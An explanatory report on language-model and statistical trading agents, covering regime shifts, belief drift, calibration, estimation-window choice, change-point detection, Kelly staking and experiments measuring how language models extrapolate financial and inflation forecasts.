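# AI Forecasting and Trading Agents in Financial Markets: Regime Shifts, Belief Drift and Reliability

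## Background: trading agents, market regimes and calibrated beliefs

A trading agent is a software system that gathers information about a financial market, makes a forecast and chooses trades, with or without a person approving them. Computers have done parts of this work since the 1970s, mostly by following rules that people wrote. Since about 2022, developers have also used language models, which are AI models trained on large amounts of text that answer in words, numbers or tool calls. A language model can therefore read news alongside prices, write out a view and issue an order. The reliability of such a system depends on how its forecasts change when market behaviour changes, and on whether its confidence is accurate enough to justify the money risked on it.

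### One decision, from data to memory

AllPath (Zhang, 2026) is a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which uses live prices and pretend money. Each strategy is stored in a plain text file, and the example included with the code is for the chip maker Nvidia. The file contains a thesis (Nvidia will keep its lead in AI chips over the next 18 to 24 months), the evidence that would overturn it, and a target of 20% of the portfolio. Its rules are to buy $8,000 of shares if the account holds none and the price is below $205, sell everything if the price falls below $170, and sell 30% of the holding once it is up more than 40%.

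During market hours, ordinary code, not a language model, compares live quotes with these rules every 15 to 60 minutes. When the price falls below $205, the purchase rule fires. Depending on the file's settings, the order either waits for the operator's approval or goes ahead automatically, but either way it must first pass a check on order size and the number of trades that day. The broker fills it at whatever price is available. After the close, a language model receives a summary of the day's trades, investigates with read-only tools for up to 12 rounds, and may propose new wording for the thesis or new numbers for the rules. The agent also writes notes that later sessions can use. When Zhang froze the data, the paper account had accumulated 141 "lessons", 37 notes on individual stocks and 36 on strategies.

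AllPath's forecast changes slowly, since it can keep the same thesis for months. Other agents make a new forecast at every turn. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) documents two fleets of agents. In one of them, DX Terminal Pro, each agent ran about every five minutes and had to buy, sell or observe. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, sets out a general form for this decision step. The model takes in time-stamped market data, memories of earlier episodes and a read-only record of positions and limits. It returns candidate trades, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a check that the trades respect the limits.

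An agent still has to turn its forecast into a position. Many agents choose a target weight, the share of the portfolio that an asset should make up. In a $40,000 account, a 20% weight means $8,000 of stock. The order is separate from the target weight. It has a quantity, a price limit and an expiry time, and it may fill late, partly or not at all. Xia and colleagues warn that a study will understate costs if it assumes the agent already holds its target weight.

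A backtest tests a strategy on past market data. Its typical flaw is look-ahead leakage, the use of information from after the simulated date, including anything a language model memorised in training. Drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its highest point, so an account that rises from $10,000 to $12,000 and then falls to $9,000 has a drawdown of 25%. Leverage is the size of a position relative to the money that backs it. At five times leverage, a 20% move against the position wipes out all of that money. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. A strategy that earns 8% a year with 10% volatility has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 when the risk-free rate is 3%.

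### Forecasters, trial-and-error learners and language-model agents

The most widely used systems are statistical forecasters. They learn from labelled examples (the state of the market at one moment, the price a second later) and output a prediction, which conventional code then acts on. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a report by the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM), covers a sample of high-frequency firms that the AFM investigated in 2022. Between 80% and 100% of these firms' equity and futures algorithms had a machine-learning component, nearly always of this forecasting type. The models used hundreds or thousands of inputs, mostly from the order book, the list of current offers to buy and sell. Hard-coded rules then used the predictions to send, amend or cancel orders. The AFM cautions that its sample does not represent high-frequency trading in general, let alone slower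 investors.

Reinforcement learning chooses actions without a separate forecast. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) defines it as learning by trial and error which action to take in each state to maximise cumulative reward. Without predicting the price, a market maker's system might find, for instance, that placing a buy order at the fifth-best price in the book has led to the most profitable sessions. None of the firms in the AFM's sample used reinforcement learning, though most thought it promising. Academic work on it is plentiful but has relied on historical data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a well-known 2006 study that trained order-execution policies on a year and a half of millisecond Nasdaq data, but does not count it as a confirmed field deployment.

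Language-model agents are new to trading. Of the 80 studies in Xia and colleagues' survey that tested such systems on trading decisions, 61 came from a search covering only March to September 2026. The earlier search used different databases, so these counts give only a rough growth rate. Language-model agents can weigh a court ruling against a price chart, which a conventional forecaster cannot do unless someone first turns the ruling into numbers. But they are mostly too slow for high-frequency strategies, which work in microseconds to milliseconds, because even a light language model takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond.

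Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, describes financial automation as moving from rules to predictions to whole workflows, but notes that one firm may run all three kinds of system together, with a language model that reads a statistical forecaster's output and sends orders to an older execution algorithm. Full delegation is still rare. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes fully autonomous trading by AI agents as "not widespread". Only 2% of respondents to a recent Bank of England survey had deployed agents with broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

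### Regimes and regime shifts

A regime is a period in which returns, volatility and the links between assets follow roughly stable statistical patterns. A regime shift is a sudden or gradual change from one set of patterns to another.

Stocks and government bonds are a good example. For about two decades, American government bonds tended to rise when stocks fell, so investors used them to offset losses on stocks. According to *Wie Inflation die Aktien-Anleihen-Korrelation aushebelt*, in the German trade publication DAS INVESTMENT, the correlation between the two averaged −0.31 from 2000 to 2021 and has averaged +0.55 since early 2023. The usual explanation is inflation. When it is high, central banks raise interest rates, which lowers the price of existing bonds. Higher rates also hurt stocks, because future profits are worth less today and companies pay more to borrow. Both markets fell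 in 2022. A standard index of 60% stocks and 40% bonds lost 15.3% that year and did not recover until June 2025, according to SalkunRakentaja's *IMF* (2026), a Finnish report on an analysis by the International Monetary Fund.

A forecaster trained on data from 2000 to 2021 could be right about each asset's average return and volatility and still misjudge the portfolio's risk. Suppose stocks have a volatility of 18% a year and bonds 7%. If the correlation between them rises from −0.31 to +0.55, the volatility of a 60/40 portfolio rises from about 10.3% to 12.6%, an increase of more than a fifth, even though neither asset has changed on its own.

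The old pattern also began with a shift, as the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) notes that the correlation went from positive to negative in the late 1990s. Observers disagree about when the latest change began. The IMF analysis dates it to the start of the pandemic in 2020. Steil (2026), in *Rising Stock-Bond Volatility Correlation Is Undermining Global Risk Models*, looks instead at the expected volatility of the two markets and finds that the link between them has strengthened since about 2013. A regime shift is therefore seldom easy to date, especially while it is happening, and an agent's designer has to decide how much contrary data to wait for before abandoning the old pattern.

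### Three sources of error

The stock–bond episode is an example of a market changing while the forecaster stays fixed. Reinforcement learning is vulnerable to such changes because its standard algorithms assume constant dynamics. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (2025) cites work in which models trained on historical data performed markedly worse in live trading. Language models have a similar problem, which Xia and colleagues call "outdated priors". Their behaviour continues to reflect patterns learned in training after the regime that produced those patterns has ended.

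Sometimes the agent changes while the market stays the same. In AllPath, the choice of language model is a configuration setting, so an operator can quickly replace the forecaster while the rest of the system looks the same. The fleets in Barton and colleagues' record went through several families of prompt template, and the researchers had to match each historical trade to the template and settings in force at that turn. Without such records, an analyst can easily mistake a software update for a change in the market.

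An agent's accumulated context can also change how it trades. A language model normally keeps no memory between calls, so developers supply one as text. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), an experiment with language-model traders in a simulated market, each agent's prompt included the note it had written in the previous period, and the agents wrote themselves a set of rules after three practice rounds. *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that looks up similar past situations before each trade and audits the outcome afterwards. Either method may help an agent learn, but a lesson drawn from one lucky purchase can also guide the next fifty, even if the model and the market haven't changed. Xia and colleagues note that an old episode may closely resemble today's prices and still mislead if it comes from a different regime.

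Replays can separate these causes. Running the old and new versions of a model on the same saved inputs isolates the effect of the update, and running one version with and without its notes isolates the effect of the context. The causes are harder to separate in live trading, where one change can lead to another. A regime shift causes losses, the agent writes lessons about them, and the operator edits the prompt in response, so the market, the notes and the prompt can all change within a month.

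### What "belief" means here

An agent's stated belief is the forecast or probability it gives when asked. Its revealed belief is the forecast its trades imply. For example, suppose a contract costs 60 cents today and pays $1 if a share closes higher on Friday. Ignoring fees, an agent trying to make money should buy it only if it thinks the chance of a higher close is above 60%. If the agent states 55% and buys anyway, its stated and revealed beliefs differ.

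Some designs record both the agent's confidence and its position. The benchmark in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) requires every decision to include a confidence between 0 and 1, and its orders specify a target portfolio weight. With ordinary assets, though, inferring a belief from a trade requires care, because the operating layer (the settings, menus, data displays and order rules around the model) also shapes the trade. The episodic-memory design forbids its agent to hold, so the agent must bet on a rise or a fall even when it considers them equally likely. In the second of Barton and colleagues' fleets, leverage rose by 0.425 for each step on a risk slider that users set in advance, so a large position there may reflect the slider setting more than any forecast.

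The developers of the same fleet had the model calculate its liquidation distance before opening a position, meaning how far the price could move against it before the exchange forcibly closed the trade. The agents stated this figure in 45% of entries but chose the same position sizes as they did without it. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated more often, 5.8% of the time against 1.2%. Barton and colleagues interpret the statement as a marker of aggressive trades, which seems more plausible than the calculation causing the losses.

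Internal state is the numerical activity inside a model, from which researchers try to read what it represents. Barton and colleagues also gave the text of each trading turn to a small model and tested whether its activity helped predict liquidations. It helped slightly, but only after the small model had read the line containing the order, so there was no sign of a warning before the decision. The trades had also come from a different, larger model. The researchers therefore decline to conclude that "the agent knew".

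A belief here is a forecast that someone can write down, compare with a trade and score against what happened, so the term doesn't require a view on machine consciousness. Belief movement is the size of any change between successive beliefs, and belief drift is a change that new evidence does not justify. An agent that goes from 60% to 75% after a strong earnings report has moved its belief, perhaps rightly, but the same change after rereading its own optimistic notes is drift. Some papers use "drift" for both.

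### Calibration and accuracy

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, suppose an agent gave a share a 70% chance of rising on each of 100 days. If the share rose on about 70 of those days, the agent was well calibrated at that level. If it rose on only 55, the agent was overconfident.

Accuracy measures only how often a forecast is on the right side, so a forecaster can be well calibrated without being very accurate, or accurate but poorly calibrated. Suppose a share rises on 53 days in 100. A forecaster who says 53% every morning is perfectly calibrated but of almost no use to a trader. Another who says 90% on every call and is right 60 times in 100 is more accurate but badly calibrated, and for a trader the poor calibration can outweigh the better accuracy. On an even-money bet of $100, the average gain would be $80 with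 a 90% chance of winning, but it is only $20 with the true 60% chance. An agent that sizes its positions using the 90% figure will stake far too much.

Averages can also hide a regime shift. If an agent's 70% forecasts come true 85 times in 100 in a calm market and 55 times in 100 in a turbulent one, then 140 of the 200 forecasts come true, which is exactly 70%. The agent looks perfectly calibrated overall, even though it was overconfident in the turbulent market, when overconfidence lost the most money.

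### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study these problems with several methods. Theorists can derive what a forecaster loses by holding on to an old pattern, given assumptions about how the market moves. In experiments, researchers ask language models financial questions, once or repeatedly, under controlled conditions and usually with no money at stake. Forecasting tests on events that have not yet happened rule out memorised answers, but researchers must wait for the outcomes. Backtests cover years of history with little effort but risk leakage. Live records avoid that risk, but most are short and may span a single regime. Simulated markets let researchers rerun a crash with different agents, although the crash is artificial. Case reports describe failures in detail but do not show how common they are. Tests of safeguards show whether a particular control catches a given fault, and surveys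 record what firms say they do.

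## Theory: why forecasts fail after a regime shift and what the error costs

Suppose a forecaster estimates a share's average daily return from the last 500 trading days, about two years, and the true average changed exactly halfway through. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026) use this case in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* to explain the choice of window, the stretch of past data that a forecaster learns from. Apart from noise, the 500-day average falls midway between the old and new averages, so it is wrong by half the change. The average of the last 250 days avoids this bias but has twice the variance, because it uses half as many observations.

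Forecasters usually compare the two windows by mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. If d is the change in the average daily return and σ is the daily volatility, the error is (d/2)² + σ²/500 for the long window and σ²/250 for the short one. The two errors are equal when d is about 0.09 times σ. For a share with a daily volatility of 1% (about 16% a year), that is a change of 0.09% a day, or roughly 22 percentage points a year. So if the share's average return had dropped from +10% a year to −10%, the forecaster would still do slightly better to keep the outdated year of data, because even a drop that severe is small compared with the noise in daily returns.

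Volatility is much easier to estimate than expected returns. If daily volatility doubles from 1% to 2% halfway through a 500-day window, the full window gives an estimate of about 1.6%, while the most recent 250 days will usually give one within 0.1 percentage points of the correct 2%. An agent that uses the same window to forecast both returns and risk will therefore get at least one of them wrong.

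Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, work out the general case for regression models. Data from before a break are more useful when the break is small, few observations have accumulated since, or the market has become noisier. Noise matters because observations from the calmer period before the break are more precise, which can make up for their bias. These results assume that the forecaster knows the date and size of the break. In practice both are uncertain, so Pesaran and Timmermann also suggest averaging the forecasts from several estimation windows, which they expect to work better than picking one window when breaks are small.

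### Choosing the window from the data

Li and colleagues measured the trade-off in simulations. In one of them, the average of a simulated series of losses jumped from 1 to 2 halfway through 2,000 observations, and each method had to forecast the loss that only 5% of observations would exceed. These are the results over the last 1,500 observations:

| Window | Average bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
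|---|---|---|---|
| 250 observations | 0.048 | 0.0047 | 0.028 |
| 500 observations | 0.097 | 0.0025 | 0.050 |
| 750 observations | 0.136 | 0.0018 | 0.071 |
| All history | 0.254 | 0.0013 | 0.125 |

Their own method adjusts the window over time, keeping the longest one whose estimate fits recent data about as well as estimates from shorter windows do. It uses resampling to decide how much worse the fit can be. Its mean squared error was 0.019, lower than any fixed window's. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) reports similar simulations for models that condense many economic series into a few factors. Choosing the window from the data cut the typical forecast error by at least 28% when relationships changed, and lost little accuracy when they were stable.

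Results from real markets are more mixed. Li and colleagues also forecast large losses on the S&P 500 index of American shares from the end of 2006 to October 2025. In the 2008 crisis, the 250-day window did much better than the full history (a score of 3.66 against 4.18, where lower is better). But the full history did slightly better in the pandemic and again during the tariff turmoil of 2025. A likely reason is that the data begin in 2005, so the full history was mostly calm in 2008 but included a crash by 2020. Short windows adapt faster once a crisis has begun, but they leave out data from the previous one. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) describes this danger in 2008, when forecasters who used short windows had no past turbulence in their data.

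The kind of model matters too. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that a forecaster's excess error is at most a constant times the sum of three terms. The first is misfit, the error that would remain with unlimited current data. The second is estimation noise, which grows with the model's complexity and shrinks with the number of observations. The third is staleness, the largest distance between today's market and the market in any period inside the window. This distance is total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two markets.

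A complex model has less misfit but needs more data to control its noise, so it has to use older data. Capponi and colleagues illustrate this with a market that drifts by a small amount η each period. The best length for the window of past data is proportional to η^(−1/2) for a straight-line model and to η^(−3/5) for a flexible one. Ignoring constants, a drift of 0.0001 a day gives a window of about 100 days for the straight-line model and 250 for the flexible one. Capponi and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid the error from stale data in the worst case.

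They then tested the idea on 17 American industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. During the period's three recessions, a linear model trained on the latest 64 months beat a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on all history in more than half the industries. Using less data in every recession would still be a poor rule, because long windows did not always do badly. In the 2001 recession, the best long-window method explained 11.7% of the variation in returns, almost as much as the 12.5% for Capponi and colleagues' adaptive procedure. In the 1990 recession, however, the medium and long windows did worse than a constant forecast of zero.

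### Models that switch between regimes

A forecaster can sort old data by regime instead of discarding them. *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) models the economy as moving between a few hidden states, each with its own parameters. The states follow a Markov chain, so the probability of each state in the next period depends only on the current state. The forecaster infers the current state from the data and updates the inference with each new observation.

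For example, a share might have two regimes, a calm one with a daily volatility of 1% and a turbulent one with 2%. A calm day has a 1% chance of being followed by a turbulent one, and a turbulent day has a 5% chance of being followed by a calm one. One morning the model puts the chance of turbulence at 5%, and the share then falls 3%. Such a fall is about 15 times as likely in the turbulent regime as in the calm one, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of turbulence to 43%. Allowing for a possible switch overnight, the model starts the next day at 42%, and its volatility forecast rises from 1.07% to 1.50%. If the share then moves only 0.5%, the probability of turbulence falls to 28%.

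The forecast changes a lot in two days, and the evidence justifies both changes. This is belief movement without belief drift, so counting every large revision as a fault would penalise a model for working properly.

In Hamilton (2016), *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, the two regimes are expansion and recession. In the official US dates, 95% of expansion quarters were followed by another expansion quarter, so an average expansion lasts about 20 quarters. A model based only on economic growth matched the official recession dates well in real time, but it classified each quarter only after a one-quarter delay, which is longer than a trader can usually wait. The number of regimes is also hard to establish. The standard statistical test doesn't work because, if there is really only one regime, the probabilities of switching have no true value to estimate.

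### How long it takes to detect a shift

Detecting whether the old regime has ended is a simpler problem, called change-point detection. The classic method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. An analyst first specifies how the data behave before and after the change. Each new observation's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its likelihood under the new behaviour to its likelihood under the old. CUSUM adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

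If the change is a doubling of daily volatility from 1% to 2%, a day on which the price moves by x% scores 0.375x² − 0.69. A move of 0.5% therefore subtracts 0.6 from the total, and a move of 3% adds 2.7. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), setting the threshold to the natural logarithm of a number of days keeps false alarms at least that many days apart on average. For an average of at most one false alarm in ten years, or 2,520 trading days, the threshold is 7.8.

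How fast the total climbs after a real change depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average score per observation once the new regime has begun. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) defines it as the integral of p₁(x) log[p₁(x)/p₀(x)], where p₀ and p₁ are the probability densities before and after the change. (The notation there differs slightly.) With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two regimes are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The expected delay is then roughly

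delay ≈ ln(time between false alarms) ÷ divergence per observation.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the rule by treating the delay as the number of observations needed to gather enough evidence to avoid false alarms, with each observation supplying a little. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the field, Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can do better than CUSUM in the worst case when false alarms are very rare.

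A doubling of volatility supplies 0.81 nats a day, so the expected delay is 7.8 divided by 0.81, or roughly ten trading days. The kernel CUSUM paper also gives an upper bound that allows for the total overshooting its threshold, which is about 17 days in this example. An agent that monitors volatility can therefore discover the change within a month.

The loss of a trading edge takes far longer to detect. Suppose a strategy's annual Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0. After T years, its average return is expected to be √T standard errors below its old level. The number of standard errors is the t-statistic, and a common threshold for it is 1.645, which a strategy that still worked would cross only one time in 20. The expected t-statistic reaches this threshold after 1.645², or about 2.7, years, when the actual t-statistic has only a 50% chance of having crossed it.

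CUSUM can't do much better. Again with one false alarm a decade, a more exact formula for a continuously updated CUSUM gives a delay of about 2.4 years. The simple delay rule gives nearly 16 years when applied to daily data, but it is misleading here because it assumes that false alarms are rare relative to the pace at which evidence arrives, and this evidence arrives at only half a nat a year. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) makes the general point that delays are longer for fainter changes.

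Fund investors, who face the same problem, often hear that it takes 40 years to establish whether a manager beats a benchmark. That is about how long the t-statistic would take to reach significance if the manager's excess returns had a Sharpe ratio of 0.26. In an abstract posted by IBM Research, Emmanuel Yashchin and colleagues say that CUSUM can detect within 40 months that a manager is only matching the benchmark. Resetting the total helps because ten good years at the start of a career no longer dilute three bad ones at the end. But 40 months is still a long time to leave an automated agent trading without an edge.

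These figures are also favourable because they assume that the analyst has described both regimes correctly. Real returns include more extreme days than the bell curve used above. A single 5% fall scores 8.7, enough to set off the volatility alarm even if the market were calm again the next day. An alarm is also little help in deciding what to forecast next. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* notes that the date of a recent break may be fairly clear while its size is not, because so few observations have come after it.

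Developers have begun to build filters of this kind around language models. But a volatility alarm would not detect whether such an agent's forecasts had lost their value, so the agent could correctly cut its risk in March and keep relying on a useless signal for another two years.

### What an overconfident stake costs

The loss from that misplaced trust depends on the size of the bets. The Kelly rule, from a 1956 paper by John Kelly, gives the stake that makes an account grow fastest in the long run. For a bet at even odds, which either doubles the stake or loses it, the rule is to stake a fraction 2p − 1 of the account, where p is the chance of winning. An agent that believes it has a 60% chance of winning should therefore stake 20%.

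Gains and losses multiply, so the measure of growth is the average logarithm of the account's change. For a stake f this is

p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f).

If the agent is right about the 60%, a 20% stake yields growth of 0.020 per bet. An account of $10,000 would typically grow to about $75,000 after 100 bets.

Now suppose the market has shifted and the true chance is 52%. The agent still has an edge, but the right stake is only 4%. The table shows the results of different stakes at these odds. The last column assumes 52 wins and 48 losses.

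| Stake | Log growth per bet | $10,000 after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (the correct Kelly stake) | +0.0008 | $10,830 |
| 5% | +0.00075 | $10,780 |
| 8% | about 0 | $10,000 |
| 10% | −0.001 | $9,040 |
| 20% (the agent's stake) | −0.012 | $2,920 |

The agent loses about 70% of its money on bets that favour it because it stakes too much on each one. With a 20% stake, a win followed by a loss raises the account by a fifth and then cuts it by a fifth, leaving 96% of the original amount. With a 4% stake, the same pair loses only 0.16%. The loss from each such pair grows with the square of the stake, while the benefit of winning slightly more often than losing grows only in proportion to the stake.

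*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives a formula for growth when bets are nearly even. Growth is roughly e × f − f²/2, where e is the edge, 2p − 1, and f is the fraction of the account staked. It is highest when the stake equals the edge and falls to zero when the stake is twice the edge. Above that, the account shrinks over time even though every bet is favourable. In this example the edge is 4%, so any stake above about 8% loses money over time.

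The average result can hide most agents' losses. Each 20% stake still has an expected profit of 0.8% of the account, so the average balance across thousands of identical agents would more than double after 100 bets. A few very lucky accounts would produce that average, while most of the others would lose money. A developer who reported only the mean return could make a ruinous staking rule look successful.

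Many investors stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) describes this as the usual way to reduce short-term risk, but treats errors in the estimated probabilities as an unsolved problem. It proves that adding an option to the portfolio can help, though in a simple model where the price can only move up or down by set amounts. With half the Kelly stake, the agent above would have staked 10% and still lost money, but a quarter would have been small enough to avoid the loss. The safe fraction depends on how overconfident the agent is, so its operator needs to measure its calibration before choosing one.

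Slow detection makes this worse. A fall in the chance of winning from 60% to 52% provides only 0.013 nats of evidence per bet. If CUSUM is set to allow one false alarm per 2,520 bets, it would need about 200 bets to detect the fall, and by then the typical account would have lost over 90% of its value. A limit on stakes protects the agent during this delay because it applies from the first bet. Records of live trading show that real agents do make sizing errors.

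### Fading patterns and returning regimes

Markets are harder to forecast than most things because profitable patterns tend to fade as people learn to predict them. A weather forecast, by contrast, has no effect on the weather. Capponi and colleagues cite research by David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff, who found that the returns to a predictor decline once it becomes widely known.

Suppose a share tends to rise 0.5% on Fridays, and trading it costs 0.1%. Once enough traders notice, they buy on Thursday, which pushes up Thursday's price and leaves less of a rise for Friday. Buying continues until the remaining gain barely covers the cost. An agent trained on nine years of the old pattern and one year of the new would still estimate the gain at 0.46%, when nearly all the profit has gone. This fading of the pattern is also the hardest kind of change to detect, because it lowers the average return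 slightly and may leave volatility alone.

Forecasts can also make themselves look correct. If many agents expect a share to rise and buy it, their purchases push the price up. A detector designed to flag failing strategies would then record unusually good results. The forecast fails when the agents run out of money to invest or try to sell at the same time.

Recessions, panics and bouts of inflation recur, however, so a forecaster who has seen a regime before does not have to learn it from scratch. Hamilton criticises models that treat each break as a one-off event for ignoring this. For example, the positive correlation between stocks and bonds in recent years also prevailed before the late 1990s. A forecaster with 50 years of data could have recognised it, while one with 20 years would have found it unprecedented.

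But there are very few examples to learn from. Capponi and colleagues had almost 27 years of test data, which contained only three recessions. If an asset rose in all three, its true chance of rising in a recession could still be as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The hundreds of trading days within each recession add little evidence, because they share the same causes and are not separate trials. If an agent entered the next recession 90% sure that the asset would rise, it would be making the Kelly mistake on the basis of only three observations. In the 1990 recession, the regime-switching model that Capponi and colleagues used for comparison did worse than a forecast of zero.

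The next regime may also be new. A model with two regimes has to describe every day as some mixture of those two, even when the day resembles neither. Hamilton discusses an alternative by the statistician Siddhartha Chib, in which each break brings new parameters. This handles new regimes better, but it isn't clear how to use it to forecast beyond the end of the data. Later researchers proposed predicting future breaks from the size and duration of past ones, which again requires enough past breaks.

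### What theory cannot settle about real agents

All of these results apply to forecasters whose method is known. A statistician can state the length of a rolling window and calculate the resulting bias. A language model has no such window, and its operator cannot remove the years before a break from its training text, which covers many decades. The prompt then adds recent prices and news. We can't tell from theory how much weight the model gives to the training text and how much to the prompt, so we can't predict whether it will keep forecasting from the old regime or abandon it after one bad week.

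The Kelly calculation also doesn't show how overconfident real agents are, or whether they stake what their stated probabilities imply. An agent that claims 60% when the true probability is 52% would do well if its operator capped every stake at 4%, while a perfectly calibrated agent could ruin itself by staking 20% on a 52% chance. Researchers have to ask agents for forecasts and check both the forecasts and the trades.

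## Experiments that ask language models for financial forecasts

Researchers can test directly how a language model weighs old data against new by showing it a series of numbers and asking what comes next. Some use a share's past returns. Others generate artificial series, for which they can calculate the best possible forecast. Still others supply economic news and compare the model's answers with a survey of people. They ask hundreds or thousands of times with different inputs, then run a regression to estimate how much each past value affected the forecast. If last month's return has a large positive weight in predicting the model's forecasts but not in predicting actual returns, the model is extrapolating, meaning it expects recent moves to continue more than the data warrant.

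### Artificial series

The usual artificial series is an AR(1) process, in which each value equals a fixed fraction of the previous value plus a random shock. The fraction is called the persistence. If the persistence is 0.4, the long-run average is zero and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 20 for the next period and 8 for the one after. At a persistence of 0, the series is pure noise and the best forecast is always the average, while at 1 the best forecast is the latest value. When Afrouzi and colleagues asked people to forecast such series, the participants treated them as more persistent than they were, especially when the true persistence was low.

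In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with six language models that could read charts. They generated 100 series for each of six levels of persistence. For each series, they showed the model a chart of the first 40 values and asked it to forecast the next two, then showed it one more value and asked again, for five rounds. They then regressed the forecasts on the latest value to estimate the persistence that the forecasts implied. The implied persistence was close to the true value for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was too high for three smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash), much as it was for people.

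The larger models lost this advantage when they had to forecast five periods ahead. Errors about persistence compound over time. If the true persistence is 0.4 and the latest value is 50, the best five-period forecast is 0.5, but a forecaster who believes the persistence is 0.8 will forecast 16. Telling the larger models the formula behind the series also made their one-period forecasts worse, although the same information had made no difference to people.

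Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave the numbers as text to the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. They compared its forecasts of the same value made two periods ahead and then one period ahead. If a forecaster uses new data properly, the revision between the two forecasts should not predict the error in the second. With pure noise, however, regressing the error on the revision gave a coefficient of −0.456, so when the model raised its forecast by 10 points, the outcome fell short of the new forecast by 4.6 points on average. The coefficient moved steadily closer to zero as persistence rose, reaching −0.260 at a persistence of 1.

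Some of this may be random error, because a forecast that happens to be too high both enlarges the revision and makes the outcome fall short of the forecast. Either way, the forecasts moved far too much. For pure noise, the best forecast is always zero, but Qwen's one-period forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9, almost as large as that of the noise (20).

### Stock returns

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) first reported that language models extrapolate from stock returns. The study used 1,283 contests from 2016 and 2017 on Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by expected performance over the coming week. GPT-4o ranked the same stocks from 12 weeks of returns, without names or dates that might have let it recall what happened next.

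Other things equal, GPT-4o ranked a stock 3.9 places higher if its return in the previous week was 10 percentage points higher, while people ranked it 1.3 places higher. The same difference a week earlier changed the model's ranking by only 0.3 places. This focus on the latest return is called a recency effect. In reality, a stock's return in the previous week had no clear relation to its return in the next, and returns two to four weeks back had a negative one, so the model's rankings tended to run opposite to the actual results.

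The gap between the model and people is partly due to the experiment's design, because the model had only past returns, while people could also use news and their knowledge of the companies. GPT-4o's stated confidence in its rankings averaged 0.73, but Chen and colleagues found that taking this confidence into account did not make the forecasts more accurate.

Qwen3-32B also extrapolated from past returns when Gao and colleagues gave it 12 months of returns for S&P 500 companies. Across 51,724 forecasts for 2016 to 2024, an extra 10 percentage points of return in the most recent month raised the forecast for the next month by 3.9 points, and the same increase one month earlier raised it by 1.1 points. Actual returns were about 0.5 points lower for each extra 10 points of return the month before.

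Recency effects also appear outside finance. In the repeated-choice tasks in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), language models chose whichever option had just done best, while people sometimes switched options after a surprise even when their last choice had paid off.

GPT-4o was better at judging risk than direction. Chen and colleagues gave the model up to ten years of monthly returns for each of about 10,000 combinations of stock and month between 1926 and 2023, and asked for an expected return and a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. The average forecast was 2.2%, twice the average outcome of 1.1%, and fewer than one forecast in 200 was negative. The ranges contained 76.9% of outcomes, close to the 80% target. In an earlier survey, finance chiefs' 80% ranges for the whole market contained only 36%. A range from the 10th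 to the 90th percentile of each stock's own past returns would have done slightly better, at 79.0%. These figures are averages over almost a century, so the model's ranges could still have been too narrow in turbulent months.

### Inflation and income

The British inflation surge of 2022 offers a rare test on a real regime shift. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, used a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021, before the surge. They asked it to answer the Bank of England's household survey in the role of each real respondent, with the same age, income, region and so on. In the main test, for February 2023, the prompt also said that food prices had recently risen by 17% and energy prices by 88%. These are the average answers, in per cent a year:

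| Horizon | Households | GPT-3.5 with price news | GPT-3.5 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current inflation | 8.6 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| One year ahead | 5.1 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| Two years ahead | 3.8 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Five years ahead | 3.9 | 5.4 | 3.3 |

The model's estimate of current inflation was close to the official figure of 9.2%. But households expected most of the surge to fade within two years, while a few months of price news raised the model's five-year forecast by 2.1 points. This resembles the AR(1) results, in which even large models expected shocks to last too long when they forecast several periods ahead. The model also matched households only on average, as the correlation between individual respondents' answers and those of their simulated counterparts was close to zero.

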